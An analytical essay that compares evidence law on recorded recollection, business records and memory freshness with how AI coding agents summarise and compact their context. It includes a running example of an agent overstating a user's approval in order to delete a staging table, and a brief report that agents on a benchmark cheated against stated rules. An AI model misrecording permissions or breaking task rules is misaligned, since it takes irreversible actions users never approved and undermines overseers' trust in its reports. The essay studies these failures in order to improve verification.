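Sometimes the person who knew the facts never sees the record. *Curtis v. Bradley* was such a case if Plumb did not read the slips that Curtis wrote. New York's highest court had already worked out the reasoning in detail in *Mayor, Etc., of N.Y. v. SEC. Ave. R.R. Co* (1886), where Andrews considered the city's claim against a tram company that had failed to repair the paving around its rails. The city had done the work itself and wanted to recover the cost of $1,971.72. It offered a time-book to prove the labour.

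John Wilt, the foreman in charge, kept the book. Under him, Patrick Madden and Charles Coughlan each supervised a gang of about ten men. Wilt visited twice a day, for a few minutes to half an hour, and Madden and Coughlan told him who had worked and for how long. Wilt testified that he had entered what they told him, and they testified that they had reported correctly, but they had not seen what he wrote.

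Madden and Coughlan could not support the book alone, because they knew who had worked but not what was in the book. Wilt knew what was in it, but he had not watched the men long enough to know their hours, and on his evidence alone the entries were "mere hearsay". Together, their testimony covered every step from the work to the written entry. Andrews admitted that the gang foremen might have misreported or that Wilt might have written something else. But mistake and fraud are possible with any witness, and he saw no reason to treat these witnesses differently.

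Part of the account of materials lacked testimony from the people who knew the facts. Madden knew how much material his gang had used. Coughlan had watched carters tip out the paving stones but relied on their count, and the city did not call the carters to testify. Andrews considered the entries based on Coughlan's figures inadmissible. He let the judgment stand only because the company had objected to the whole account rather than to those entries. Another court applied the same reasoning in *Collins v. Carlin*, holding time-books inadmissible without testimony from the men who had kept and reported the time, or from the workers who had reported their own hours.

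Andrews limited his ruling to accounts kept in the ordinary course of business from reports that someone had a duty to make. A private note of something a person happened to mention would not qualify. Edmund Morgan's 1927 argument about "combined oaths" concerned any memorandum that two or more people produce jointly. In the passage that Hale quotes, Morgan conceded that dividing the testimony makes cross-examination somewhat harder. He still thought the court and jury had adequate means of judging the record, as long as someone produced the memorandum and it would have been admissible if the observer had written it himself.

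*Rathbun v. Brancatella* (Minturn, 1919), a New Jersey case with facts much like those of the woman and her companion, fails Morgan's condition. The case arose from a fatal collision in Bayonne. A bystander named Menandier saw the car's number plate and shouted the number to a schoolteacher, Miss Sullivan, who went indoors and wrote it on an envelope. Within about fifteen minutes she gave the number to a police officer, and an official later matched it to the defendant's car. Sullivan threw the envelope away before the trial. She remembered the number because she had written it down and repeated it at several hearings.

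The defendant argued that the evidence from Sullivan and the officer was hearsay. Minturn disagreed, reasoning that they were testifying only that the number Menandier called out was the number that reached the police, not offering it as proof of who owned the car. This is hard to accept as a full answer, because the number helped the dead man's widow only if it was the one on the car that hit him, and that depended on Menandier being right about the plate.

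Minturn also relied on a better principle, that if a witness testifies that he truthfully told someone a fact he has since forgotten, the listener may testify about what the witness said. He quoted the example of an interpreter who swears that he translated correctly and a stenographer who swears that she recorded the translation correctly. The reasoning is the same as in the time-book case. A later New Jersey court followed *Rathbun* in *Chalmers v. Anthony*, where a bystander had given a plate number to the police. The Advisory Committee and the Senate both cited *Rathbun* in support of records made by several people. The case supports the idea of a chain of witnesses, but because the envelope was gone, the jury had no record to compare with Sullivan's account.

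### Checking the line about the staging table

Suppose the working agent wrote "the user approved deleting the staging table" in its summary. On the hearsay view, the agent's authorship is not a reason to believe the line. The line does have some safeguards, since the agent had the user's message in its context and did not have to rely on another system's report of it. But the most likely error is one of narration, since the agent may have turned "clean up staging" into permission to delete a table. The agent could have avoided that error because it had the message in its context, but the line itself is no evidence that it did.

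The agent could have obtained better evidence before the transcript left its context. It could have compared the line with the message, noticed that the message did not mention deletion, and replaced the line with the user's exact words. A later reader could then see the ambiguity and ask the user what "clean up" meant.

Suppose that a separate model wrote the line. If the working agent continues from that summary without comparing it with the transcript, it is in much the same position as the witness who signed without reading. But if the software gives the agent the draft while the transcript is still in its context, the agent can do what the North Carolina witness did with the detective's statement. It can find the user's message, see that the draft goes too far, and correct it. On the hearsay view, the corrected summary deserves as much trust as one the agent wrote and checked itself,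 and more than one it wrote and never checked. Someone who regards a self-written summary as the agent's memory would rely on it even if the agent had never checked it.

The check has to make the agent compare its summary with the transcript. If software only showed the agent the summary, invited changes and treated a reply of "no changes" as adoption, as the court did in the assault case, a language model could give that reply without comparing anything. Requiring the agent to quote the part of the transcript that supports each important line would be more convincing, because an engineer could read the quotations later. The check also has to happen while the transcript and summary still fit together in the context window.

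Morgan's argument does not remove the need for the check, even though the software can pass the user's message to the summariser word for word, which is more dependable than a foreman's spoken report. Wilt only had to write down names and hours, and Sullivan a number. The summariser has to work out what "clean up staging" means, so its job is closer to the interpreter's, and it can get the meaning wrong even when it receives an exact copy of the message.

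Even a careful comparison can verify only what the transcript contains. If a second agent had spoken to the user and told the working agent that "the user is happy to lose the staging table", the summary might match that report. The working agent would still be in Coughlan's position, vouching for a count somebody else had made. To verify what the user said, it would need the user's original message.

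Repeated compaction causes a related problem. Westman notes that courts have also required a party offering recorded recollection to produce the original record if it can, or a verified copy if the original is unavailable. When the software compacts the conversation a second time, the new summary may paraphrase the old one. The agent's approval of the old wording does not cover the new, so the agent would have to check again, against the transcript if the software has kept it.

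Adoption also does little to catch errors of perception. If the woman misread a B as an 8 and her companion wrote down the 8 she called out, she will look at his note and approve it. An agent that misunderstood the user's message may misunderstand it the same way when it checks the summary.

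## Trust based on how a record is made, whoever writes it

Suppose the driver who hit the cyclist parks across town, in a garage where an attendant types each car's plate number into a log as the car enters. A year later the attendant remembers neither the car nor the driver, and he may no longer work there. American courts will usually still admit the log, and nobody has to vouch for this particular entry the way the woman has to vouch for her envelope.

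On a third view of recorded recollection, the garage's log and the woman's envelope both deserve belief because of the process that produced them. Authorship is at most a sign of a good process. The woman's handwriting is reassuring because she saw the plate herself, so nobody had to relay the number to her. A stranger's record made by an equally good process would deserve equal trust.

### The business records exception

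Lawyers would offer the log under Rule 803(6), the exception for business records, which organisations make as a regular practice. At common law, a party offering such a record had to call everyone who had helped to gather, pass on or write down the information, or account for their absence. New York City met that requirement for most of the labour in its time-book, but not for the paving stones that the carters had counted. The Federal Rules' drafters called the requirement "burdensome and crippling" in their notes. Edmund Morgan, who defended joint records on the basis of combined oaths, also chaired the committee whose 1927 study led Congress to remove it. Congress did so for the federal courts in 1936 by passing a statute that left the requirement out.

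Under the present rule, someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The organisation must have kept the record as part of a regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. The custodian of the records or another qualified witness can testify to all this or certify it in writing. The judge can still exclude the record if the other side shows that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

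The drafters listed four explanations that lawyers had given for the unusual reliability of business records:

- **Checking.** Someone checks the records systematically. The garage might compare its log with the night's ticket stubs.
- **Habit.** Regular, continuous work produces habits of precision. The attendant types hundreds of plates a week.
- **Reliance.** The business has experience of relying on its records. A garage that logs the wrong plates will bill the wrong people and hear from them.
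- **Duty.** An employee has to keep accurate records as a continuing part of the job.

A comparison with recorded recollection shows how much of the witness's role these can replace.

| Element | Recorded recollection, Rule 803(5) | Business record, Rule 803(6) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The witness once knew the matter | Someone who knew it made the record or supplied the information |
| Timing | While the matter was fresh in the witness's memory | At or near the time of the event |
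| Accuracy | Usually the witness vouches for this record | Regular practice supports it, unless the other side shows a reason for distrust |
| Memory today | The witness cannot testify fully and accurately | Irrelevant |
| Who lays the foundation | Usually the witness who made or adopted the record | A custodian, another qualified witness or a certificate |
| Type of record | Any record, including a single note | A record made as a regular practice |
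| What the jury receives | A reading aloud, unless the other side offers the paper | The record itself |

Some courts had required the person who supplied a business record to have taken part in the events. The drafters left that requirement out of the rule because someone who only observes events, such as the weather, can still keep a good record of them. This fits the process view, which gives participants no special standing.

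The process view fits the envelope less well. The woman may never have written down a plate number before, so there is no practice to examine and no known error rate. A defender can answer that the foundation for recorded recollection itself describes a small process, in which someone who saw the plate wrote it down at once. That accounts for the knowledge and freshness requirements. But when the woman vouches for the envelope, she is vouching for one particular number, not for how well people copy plates. The process view can treat her assurance as further evidence about how she made the record, but it has trouble explaining why courts usually require that assurance.

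### Careful copying from a poor source

Good record-keeping cannot fix information that was unreliable when it arrived. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), a motorcyclist had died in a collision with the defendants' truck. A police officer who had not seen the collision talked to people at the scene and filed a report. The defendants offered the report under New York's version of the business records statute, and the trial judge excluded it.

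Hubbs, writing for the state's highest court, agreed with the trial judge. The bystanders had no business duty to tell the officer anything, and the report did not show whether they had seen the collision or were repeating what others had told them. The statute saved a party from calling every clerk who had handled a piece of information, but it did not make a bystander's account reliable just because an officer had written it down.

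The garage's log could have the same defect if the attendant types whatever number the driver calls through the window, because the log then records only what the driver said. If the attendant reads each plate from the car, someone with a duty to be accurate has carried out every step.

A summariser can also copy accurately from a poor source. Suppose the coding agent had opened a project file containing a comment by an unknown author, "owner has approved removing staging". A summariser might turn this into "the user approved deleting the staging table". Even if the summary kept the comment's exact words, an agent relying on it would have no good evidence of approval.

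The drafters kept "verbal acts", words that themselves affect people's legal rights, outside the definition of hearsay. The user's message, "Yes, clean up staging when you're done", is similar because it gives permission. The agent needs to know whether the user typed it and what it permitted, but not whether the user was well informed. That would matter if the user had typed "nothing reads from that table any more", because the user could be mistaken. *Johnson v. Lutz* is therefore a warning about the factual claims in a summary more than about the permissions, provided that the permissions really came from the user.

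### Output with no human declarant

If the garage replaces its attendant with a camera that reads plates, no person makes the entry. The log then falls outside the hearsay rule, as an agent's summary does, and the garage doesn't need the exception in Rule 803(6). It still has to authenticate the log. One way, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the system and show that it "produces an accurate result". A party can therefore already authenticate a record with evidence about the process that produced it, without identifying an author.

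Authentication, however, requires only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), who chairs the federal committee, wrote that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output because the rule's remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That is a reason to look for another remedy, but it does not make the output more reliable.

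The committee looked instead to the law on expert testimony. Under Rule 702, such testimony must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, and come from reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied to the case. A judge can apply those standards when an expert relies on an AI system, but they may not apply when the witness is a technician who, in Furman's phrase, merely "pressed the button".

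Proposed Rule 707, which the committee published for comment in August 2025, was meant to close this gap. Its main provision, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), is that if a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply to the same content from a witness, the court may admit the evidence only if it meets the Rule 702 standards. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee's example was an AI report concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis. The draft exempted simple instruments such as thermometers.

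Many of the public comments criticized the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that, taken literally, it would cover a computer printout. The group also predicted, in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The American Association for Justice feared that surveillance footage and location data, which courts routinely admit, would have to meet a stricter standard. Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" as a more precise term, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

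Other comments disagreed about whether a rule was needed. The Justice Department, which had cast the only vote against publishing the draft, argued that existing rules cover the evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some commentators wanted to require an expert every time. Others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough and worried that poorer litigants could not afford experts. Testimony in a hearing packet from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) included the objection that standards written for human experts are hard to apply to models and algorithms.

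The committee's redraft replaces "machine-generated" with a definition of artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. It ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note gives validation tests and studies showing a low error rate as examples of proof. Under the note, judges would also consider whether anyone had tested the system in similar conditions, what records it keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

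In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish this version for comment and to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. When the experts met the committee on October 15, they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November 3, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

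Even if a court adopted the redraft, it probably would not cover the line about the staging table, because Rule 702 would not apply if a person gave the same content. An ordinary witness could testify that a user approved something. The line would therefore fall outside both the hearsay rule and Rule 707. Still, the note's questions about testing, deletion and auditing are useful for an engineer to ask about a summary.

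### Judging a summary by its process

An engineer who takes the process view would ask the same questions about a self-written summary and an externally written one, starting with what the writer could see. A summariser that receives messages one at a time may get the user's "yes" without the question it answered. One that receives the whole conversation but not the tool results may have no record that "staging" refers to a table other programs use. The working agent often has better access than an outside summariser, but the engineer can remove that difference by giving both the same transcript.

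The record also depends on the instructions for writing it, whichever model receives them. A model told to record progress and next steps will tend to note that deletion comes next, but may cut the reason it is allowed to a few words or omit it. A model told to record every permission and restriction in the user's exact words would preserve "clean up staging".

The engineer can then measure errors by taking finished tasks for which the software kept the transcripts and comparing every approval recorded in the summaries with what the user typed. If the agent's own summaries misstate nine approvals in 200 and a separate model's misstate two, she should prefer the separate model for recording approvals, assuming the sample is fair and the separate model doesn't leave out more of them. If the figures are reversed, she should prefer the agent. Authorship may help explain the result, but it gives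 her no further reason for trust.

An error rate describes a group of records, and the engineer has to choose the group. Most approvals might be as plain as "yes, delete the staging table", which any competent summariser will get right. A summariser with two errors in 200 could therefore be wrong about half of the ambiguous ones. Reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, faces the same difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. The process behind any belief can be described more or less broadly, and its reliability can vary with the description. The engineer can reduce the problem by testing vague approvals separately, but the next user may be vague in a way she did not test.

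Finally, she would ask whether each line links to its source. A linked line can still be false, but the agent or the engineer can check it against the user's message before anything is deleted, so they need not rely on an average to decide about one table.

### What memory systems record about origin

Researchers who study agents call this kind of history provenance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works that record, connect, constrain or evaluate the steps of an agent's work, or that supply the foundations for doing so. It represents a run as a graph whose nodes are pieces of information, such as messages and memories, and events, such as tool calls. Typed links record how the nodes are related. A narrower view of the graph keeps only the evidence links, which record whether one item supports, contradicts, invalidates or supplies content for another.

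The two views separate influence from support. As Wang and colleagues point out, a false memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. If the agent deletes the staging table because of its summary, the summary influenced the deletion whether or not the user allowed it. The survey also treats where a claim came from and whether that source supports it as separate questions. The line about approval came from the message "yes, clean up staging when you're done", but the message may not support it. A link from the line to the message would show an engineer where to look, but she would still have to read the message to judge whether it supports the line.

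Wang and colleagues add two properties that lawyers would recognise. Provenance origin describes how a system produced its records, and trace assurance describes how well it protects them from later changes. Both matter for the staging line. A link the software logged automatically is different evidence from one the summariser supplied, because a summariser that misreads a message can also cite the wrong one. And a link is of little use if the transcript has changed since the link was made.

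The survey found few reports of tamper-evident records, and no benchmark in its catalogue tested the complete chain of provenance. It also found that the systems it reviewed made only limited use of detailed provenance for several purposes at once, such as checking claims and tracing failures. The researchers found their material by following citations from fifteen starting works, and nobody outside the team coded it, so other systems may do better.

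Hindsight, a memory system from December 2025, records what kind of thing each memory is. Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, divide an agent's memory into four networks:

- The world network holds facts about the outside world, such as where Alice works.
- The experience network holds the agent's own actions, written in the first person, such as having recommended a park to her.
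- The opinion network holds the agent's judgments, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1 and the time the agent formed it.
- The observation network holds neutral summaries of people and things, which the system builds from the facts in the world and experience networks.

A memory can also record when something happened and when someone mentioned it. In the researchers' own comparison, none of eight earlier systems separated facts from opinions or kept confidence scores.

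This separation would help with the staging table if the system stored "the user typed 'clean up staging'" as a fact and "the user probably meant deletion" as an opinion. But a language model extracts the facts, so the ambiguity may be lost before the sorting begins. If the extractor writes "the user approved deleting the staging table", the system would probably store that line as a fact about the world, because it looks like one. Hindsight also deliberately combines related remarks into one narrative entry, which preserves their context but loses some of the exact wording.

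On LongMemEval, a test of memory over long conversations, an open-source model scored 83.6% with Hindsight and 39.0% when it received the full conversation instead. Several of the researchers work at Vectorize.io, which develops Hindsight. Besides separating facts from opinions, Hindsight changes how the agent finds its memories, so the two scores do not measure how much the separation contributed.

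### What a regular process leaves out

People who give weight to authorship can reply that a regular, accurate process may still leave out what matters. The garage attendant might notice a car's broken headlight, but his log has space only for the plate. The woman who saw the collision would have written "broken headlight" on her envelope because she knew why she was making the note.

An agent's task can involve the same kind of detail. Suppose the user mentioned early on that the finance team still looks at staging on Fridays. Later the agent found a weekly report that reads from the table and planned to move the report before deleting anything. A summariser with a standard prompt could correctly record the task, its state and the next step but omit the remark about Fridays. The agent might have kept the remark because it had just seen, while working, why it mattered.

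Omissions are especially dangerous if the reader treats a missing entry as evidence. Rule 803(7) lets a party use the absence of an entry to prove that something did not happen, if the organisation regularly recorded such things and nothing suggests that the record is untrustworthy. The garage's log is therefore evidence that a car did not enter, but not that every headlight worked. An agent whose summary mentions no restriction on deleting the table may conclude that the user gave none, but that inference is sound only if the summariser reliably records every restriction.

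A defender of the process view can call the omission a fault in the process and change the prompt. She can also point out that the remark and the weekly report were both in the transcript, so another model could have connected them. This answer is good if the outside summariser receives everything the agent had, but weaker if the software withholds the agent's reasoning, which may be where the agent worked out the connection. Omissions are also harder to count than misstatements, because the tester needs to know what the summary should have included, and that may become clear only later in the task.

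Someone who trusts records because of how they are made has a different objection. Business records are reliable partly because people affected by mistakes complain to whoever keeps the records. Workers complain when a time-book error costs them a day's pay, and drivers complain when a garage bills them for someone else's stay. Nobody may complain about a wrong line in an agent's summary until somebody needs the deleted table, and by then the software may have discarded the transcript that would explain the mistake. Summarising every conversation in the same way makes the summaries as regular as business records, but it doesn't provide this correction.

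Before an action as hard to reverse as deleting a table, she would want someone to compare this particular line with the transcript. A defender of the process view can agree and make that comparison a standard step, but the two would still disagree about who can do it. On the hearsay view, the working agent has to approve the line, because it received the user's message and is the nearest thing to a witness. On the process view, any model that has the transcript and a low error rate can do the check.

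## Whether the record is made while the matter is fresh

The woman who saw the hit-and-run wrote the plate number on her envelope within moments. If she had waited until that evening or the following month, the judge would have had to decide whether the matter was still fresh in her memory. Hale limited the delay because a lawyer at trial can't test a memory that the witness has since lost.

### How long courts have allowed

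Judges have described the permitted delay in many ways. Hale collected phrases such as "shortly after", "contemporaneous with the transaction" and "presently committed to writing". He reported that courts had accepted delays of two weeks and a month but rejected a delay of four months.

The refusal came in *Putnam v. United States* (1896). A jury had convicted the president of a bank in Exeter, New Hampshire, of taking its bonds. At the trial, a bank examiner named Dorr could not recall whether the president had told him what he had done with the bonds. The prosecutor presented Dorr with his December 1893 grand jury testimony about a conversation on August 3. Dorr replied that he did "not dispute the record" and then agreed with parts of it.

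White, writing for the Supreme Court, held that the trial judge should not have allowed this, and the Court set aside the conviction on that count. A record helps only if the witness's memory was better when he made it than it is at the trial. White thought nobody could assume that after more than four months. He listed earlier cases in which courts had accepted delays of a week, eight days and a fortnight. In a Maryland case, a witness had made a statement five months after the event at the request of someone with an interest in the case, and the court had refused it.

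*Putnam* was strictly a case about refreshing a witness's memory, but Dorr seems to have been assenting to a transcript more than remembering, so White's argument fits recorded recollection well. White applied the time limit to refreshing too, though many courts have since dropped it there. Temple Law's *The Memory Disconnect* criticises the result, because lawyers can now prompt a witness with a document written years after the event.

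Hale stated the usual requirement that a record be made "at or near the time" of the event. The federal rules keep that wording for business records, but Rule 803(5) instead requires that the matter was fresh in the witness's memory when the record was made. English judges had long described events as "recent, and fresh" in a witness's recollection. Because Rule 803(5) mentions only freshness on timing, a judge can consider what the witness was trying to remember as well as how long she waited to record it.

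### What the forgetting curve supports

In 1928 Robert Hutchins, who taught evidence at Yale, and the psychologist Donald Slesinger argued that judges were setting time limits without knowing how fast people forget. In the passage that Hale quotes, they made three claims:

- The amount forgotten by the end of the first hour and by the end of the fourth differs by only 6 to 10%, so courts were right to stop requiring a record made on the spot.
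- A court that accepts a delay of two days has no reason to reject anything recorded within a month.
- What a witness forgets between one month and six is negligible.

On this reasoning, a court that accepted a month's delay should also have accepted Dorr's four months.

The forgetting curve goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorised lists of nonsense syllables in 1879 and 1880 and relearned them after various delays. He measured "savings", the share of the original learning time saved on relearning. If a list took 25 repetitions to learn and 20 to relearn, the savings were 20%. Murre and Dros (2015) repeated the experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*. Dros was the only subject and spent about 70 hours on it. They compared his results with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

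| Delay | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 54.4% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| 1 hour | 44.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
| 9 hours | 35.8% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 36.5% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 16.8% |
| 31 days | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

The claim about the first four hours holds up. Nobody tested a four-hour delay, but Ebbinghaus's 1885 equation gives a fall in savings of about nine percentage points between the first hour and the fourth. The claim about a month is weaker. Between two days and 31 days, savings fell by 7 to 11 points for three of the subjects and by 19 for Dros, or about 9 after correcting for his slower learning as the experiment went on. None of the four waited longer than 31 days, so their results don't test the claim about six months.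 One early experimenter tested delays of up to 120 days, but Murre and Dros found his design uneven.

The steep beginning of the curve supports a much shorter limit, although Hutchins and Slesinger used its flat end to argue for longer ones. All four subjects lost between 42 and 56 points in the first twenty minutes. To avoid most of this loss, a judge would have to require the woman to write the number down almost at once. A judge who accepted a day's delay would have little reason to refuse a month's, and the curve doesn't support drawing a line between one month and four.

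The flat end of the forgetting curve also helps White. If people forget almost nothing after the first month, Dorr's memory at trial should have been nearly as good as it was when he testified to the grand jury about a year earlier, so that testimony would add little.

Savings don't measure how much of an event a witness still remembers. When Dros tried to recall the syllables before relearning them, his scores fell much less steeply than his savings did. The syllables were also meaningless by design, which is why the Australian Law Reform Commission objected to applying the curve to witnesses in *Representations ‘fresh in the memory’*. It pointed to three studies in which John Yuille and others interviewed witnesses to real shootings. The witnesses' accounts were more than 80% accurate after intervals of four months to two years, although they were less accurate about people's age, height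 and weight.

The ALRC acknowledged in a footnote that other researchers have failed to reproduce those results. It had more confidence in a pattern from laboratory studies, in which people who see something disturbing remember the central action better and the background less well. The woman may therefore remember the collision for years. But the plate number is a string of characters with no meaning for her, so it is more like Ebbinghaus's syllables than like the shootings. His curve is probably a better guide to her memory of the plate than to her memory of the crash.

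Delay also gives other people time to influence the witness. In an experiment that Temple Law describes, Elizabeth Loftus showed people films of car accidents, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other and others how fast they were going when they "smashed" each other. A week later, those who had heard "smashed" tended to remember broken glass, though the film showed none. A record made before anyone questions the witness avoids this danger, even if she would have forgotten nothing by waiting.

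### "Fresh in the memory" in Australia

Australian judges have disagreed about whether "fresh" describes the time that has passed or the state of the memory. The leading case, *Graham v The Queen* (1998), did not involve a written record. A young woman had told a friend in 1994 that her father had sexually abused her about six years earlier, when she was a child. New South Wales had a hearsay exception for such statements if the speaker testified and the events had been "fresh in the memory" when the statement was made. Levine, a judge in the state's appeal court, held that freshness concerned the "quality" of the memory, and that a person might never forget some events.

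The High Court of Australia disagreed and ordered a new trial. Gaudron, Gummow and Hayne held that "fresh" means recent or immediate, and that courts would very likely measure the delay in "hours or days". They reasoned that arguments about vividness would distract from the evidence the witness gave in court, and that a late statement adds little if the witness still claims to remember the events vividly. They also noted that memories change with time, however sincere the person is. Callinan allowed for rare exceptions but wanted to spare courts separate hearings about how vivid a memory had been.

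Two of these reasons assume a witness who still remembers, so they don't apply to the woman with the envelope, who has no present memory of the plate for the record to distract from or duplicate. The point about memories changing applies fully to her, as does Callinan's practical concern. A judge can more easily establish when she wrote the number than how clearly she remembered it.

Lower courts soon sought flexibility. In *R v Adam*, a trial judge considered an event still fresh in memory when a statement was made seven weeks later, and the appeal court thought this view had "much to commend it". The ALRC recommended that judges consider more than elapsed time, and New South Wales changed its statute in response to *Graham*. The current section 66, in AustLII's *New South Wales Consolidated Acts*, lets a court consider the nature of the event, the person's age and health, and the delay.

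The amended test fits the psychology of memory better, but the phrase "the nature of the event" can obscure the fact that a witness may remember some details of an event better than others. A witness may have a fresh memory of a collision and a poor one of a number plate seen in the same second. A court that considers the event as a whole may accept a late record of the detail most likely to be wrong.

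### Freshness for an agent

A transcript does not change over time. If the coding agent pauses overnight, the user's message, "yes, clean up staging when you're done", is still there word for word in the morning. A summary that the agent writes just before compaction may come hours after the message and still satisfy White's test, because the agent had the exact words when it wrote the summary and no longer has them.

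Still, a model can overlook a message that is in its context. *Slipstream* (2026) cites drops in accuracy of 13.9 to 85% as contexts grew longer, even when all the relevant information was still present. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) reviews several tests of this problem. In one, models used information at the beginning or end of a long text more reliably than information in the middle. In another, RULER, barely half of the models advertised as having a context window of at least 32,000 tokens handled texts of that length adequately.

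A third test, NoLiMa, is closest to the staging example. It removes the words shared by the question and the passage that answers it, and accuracy was far lower than on simpler searches. A summariser looking for what the user has approved faces the same problem, since "clean up staging" contains neither "approve" nor "delete".

Many of these tests used models that developers have since replaced, and newer results are more encouraging. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran agents on long research and programming tasks and varied how much text could accumulate before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, showed no measurable change in task performance. That suggests the longer contexts did them little harm, although 380,000 tokens is less than two-fifths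 of their windows. A good score also doesn't show that a model would notice one short message from the user.

*Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction typically removes 90 to 99% of the tokens, and that summaries become less stable in length and content as the context grows. Two summaries of the same long transcript may therefore keep different details, and an engineer can't predict from one what the other will lose.

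The closest equivalent to a record made promptly would be a note that the agent saves as soon as the user replies. The user's message is then at the end of the agent's context, where models tend to read reliably, and little other text has arrived that could affect how the agent interprets it. If the agent waits, it may read the comment in a project file claiming that the owner has approved removing staging, and mix that claim with what the user said.

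Writing a note early has a drawback too, because the agent doesn't yet know what will matter. The user's remark about the finance team, for example, may seem idle until the agent finds the weekly report. The woman with the envelope didn't have this problem, because anyone who sees a car drive off after hitting a cyclist knows that the plate matters. An agent would do best to save the user's words early and interpret them later.

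### Summaries of summaries

Only the first compaction is sure to include the user's message. After that, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), widely used coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI build each new summary on the previous one. Each pass can lose more, and no later pass restores what an earlier one left out. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this "summarization drift" and gives the example of a 350-turn history that is summarised at least three times in a week.

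A small calculation shows how such losses can accumulate. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose each pass keeps a given detail with probability 0.95, independently of the others. After ten passes the detail survives with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

An engineer who checked any single pass would find it 95% reliable, yet the tenth summary would be missing two details in every five.

Salle and colleagues measured something similar on ProgramBench, a set of tasks in which an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The opening message tells the agent not to copy the original program, use the internet, or submit work derived from the original. After compaction, the agent has these three rules only if its summary repeats them. The summarising prompt asked the agent to keep such constraints, and a separate model then checked which rules were missing.

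On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The first pass therefore lost about 31% of the rules. Each later pass lost on average about 7% of the remaining rules up to the tenth, and about 5% after that. The later losses are close to the rate in the illustration, but the first is much higher, even though the agent wrote that summary with the rules still in its context. Freshness protected the rules poorly because the agent could omit a rule without forgetting it.

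The averages need some caution because they combine models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. The GPT models also compacted 15 to 28 times per run at the lowest threshold, so they may account for most of the later summaries. If so, part of the rise in omissions comes from the changing mix of models, and a single run may lose rules more slowly than the averages suggest. Few runs went beyond 28 compactions. The missing rules did not explain why agents cheated, because the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

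The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because a detail prominent enough to survive one pass will probably survive the next. Suppose instead that half the details always survive and the other half survive each pass with probability 0.90. The first summary still keeps 95% of the details on average, and the tenth keeps about 67%, more than before. But a detail in the vulnerable half has only a 35% chance of lasting ten passes.

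Restrictions seem to be among the details more easily lost. Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions where users had stated 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost about 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a summarising model keeps what it needs to continue, and that an agent can recover much of the rest from its own files. But a user's request to leave a table alone may appear only in the conversation.

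The 81% depends on another language model's judgment, and using a judge from a different model family raised the measured losses from 19% to 24.5%. In COMPINT, an earlier test that Salle and colleagues describe, about 17% of such constraints survived. That test mostly used open-weight models and cut the transcripts off at 100,000 tokens, so the 17% isn't directly comparable with the 81%.

A summary can distort facts as well as lose them. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long, then asked it about 20 of them. Claude answered 8 correctly and reported that it no longer had the other 12. This is reassuring, since an agent that knows it has lost something can ask the user again. But with only 20 questions, the true rate of wrong answers could still be more than one in ten. A fact about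 a drug is also harder to misread than a vague instruction. If the first summary turns "clean up staging" into approval to delete a table, later summaries may preserve the error.

Colaco and Lahjouji are more pessimistic about repeated summarising. They expect task errors to grow faster than linearly with the number of compactions if the agent can't recover the discarded text, and to stay level if it can. In the illustration, however, losses slow down because each pass leaves fewer details to lose, and the rule losses on ProgramBench slow down in the same way. Task errors could still accelerate if a task fails when any one of several details is missing.

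### The original and the copy

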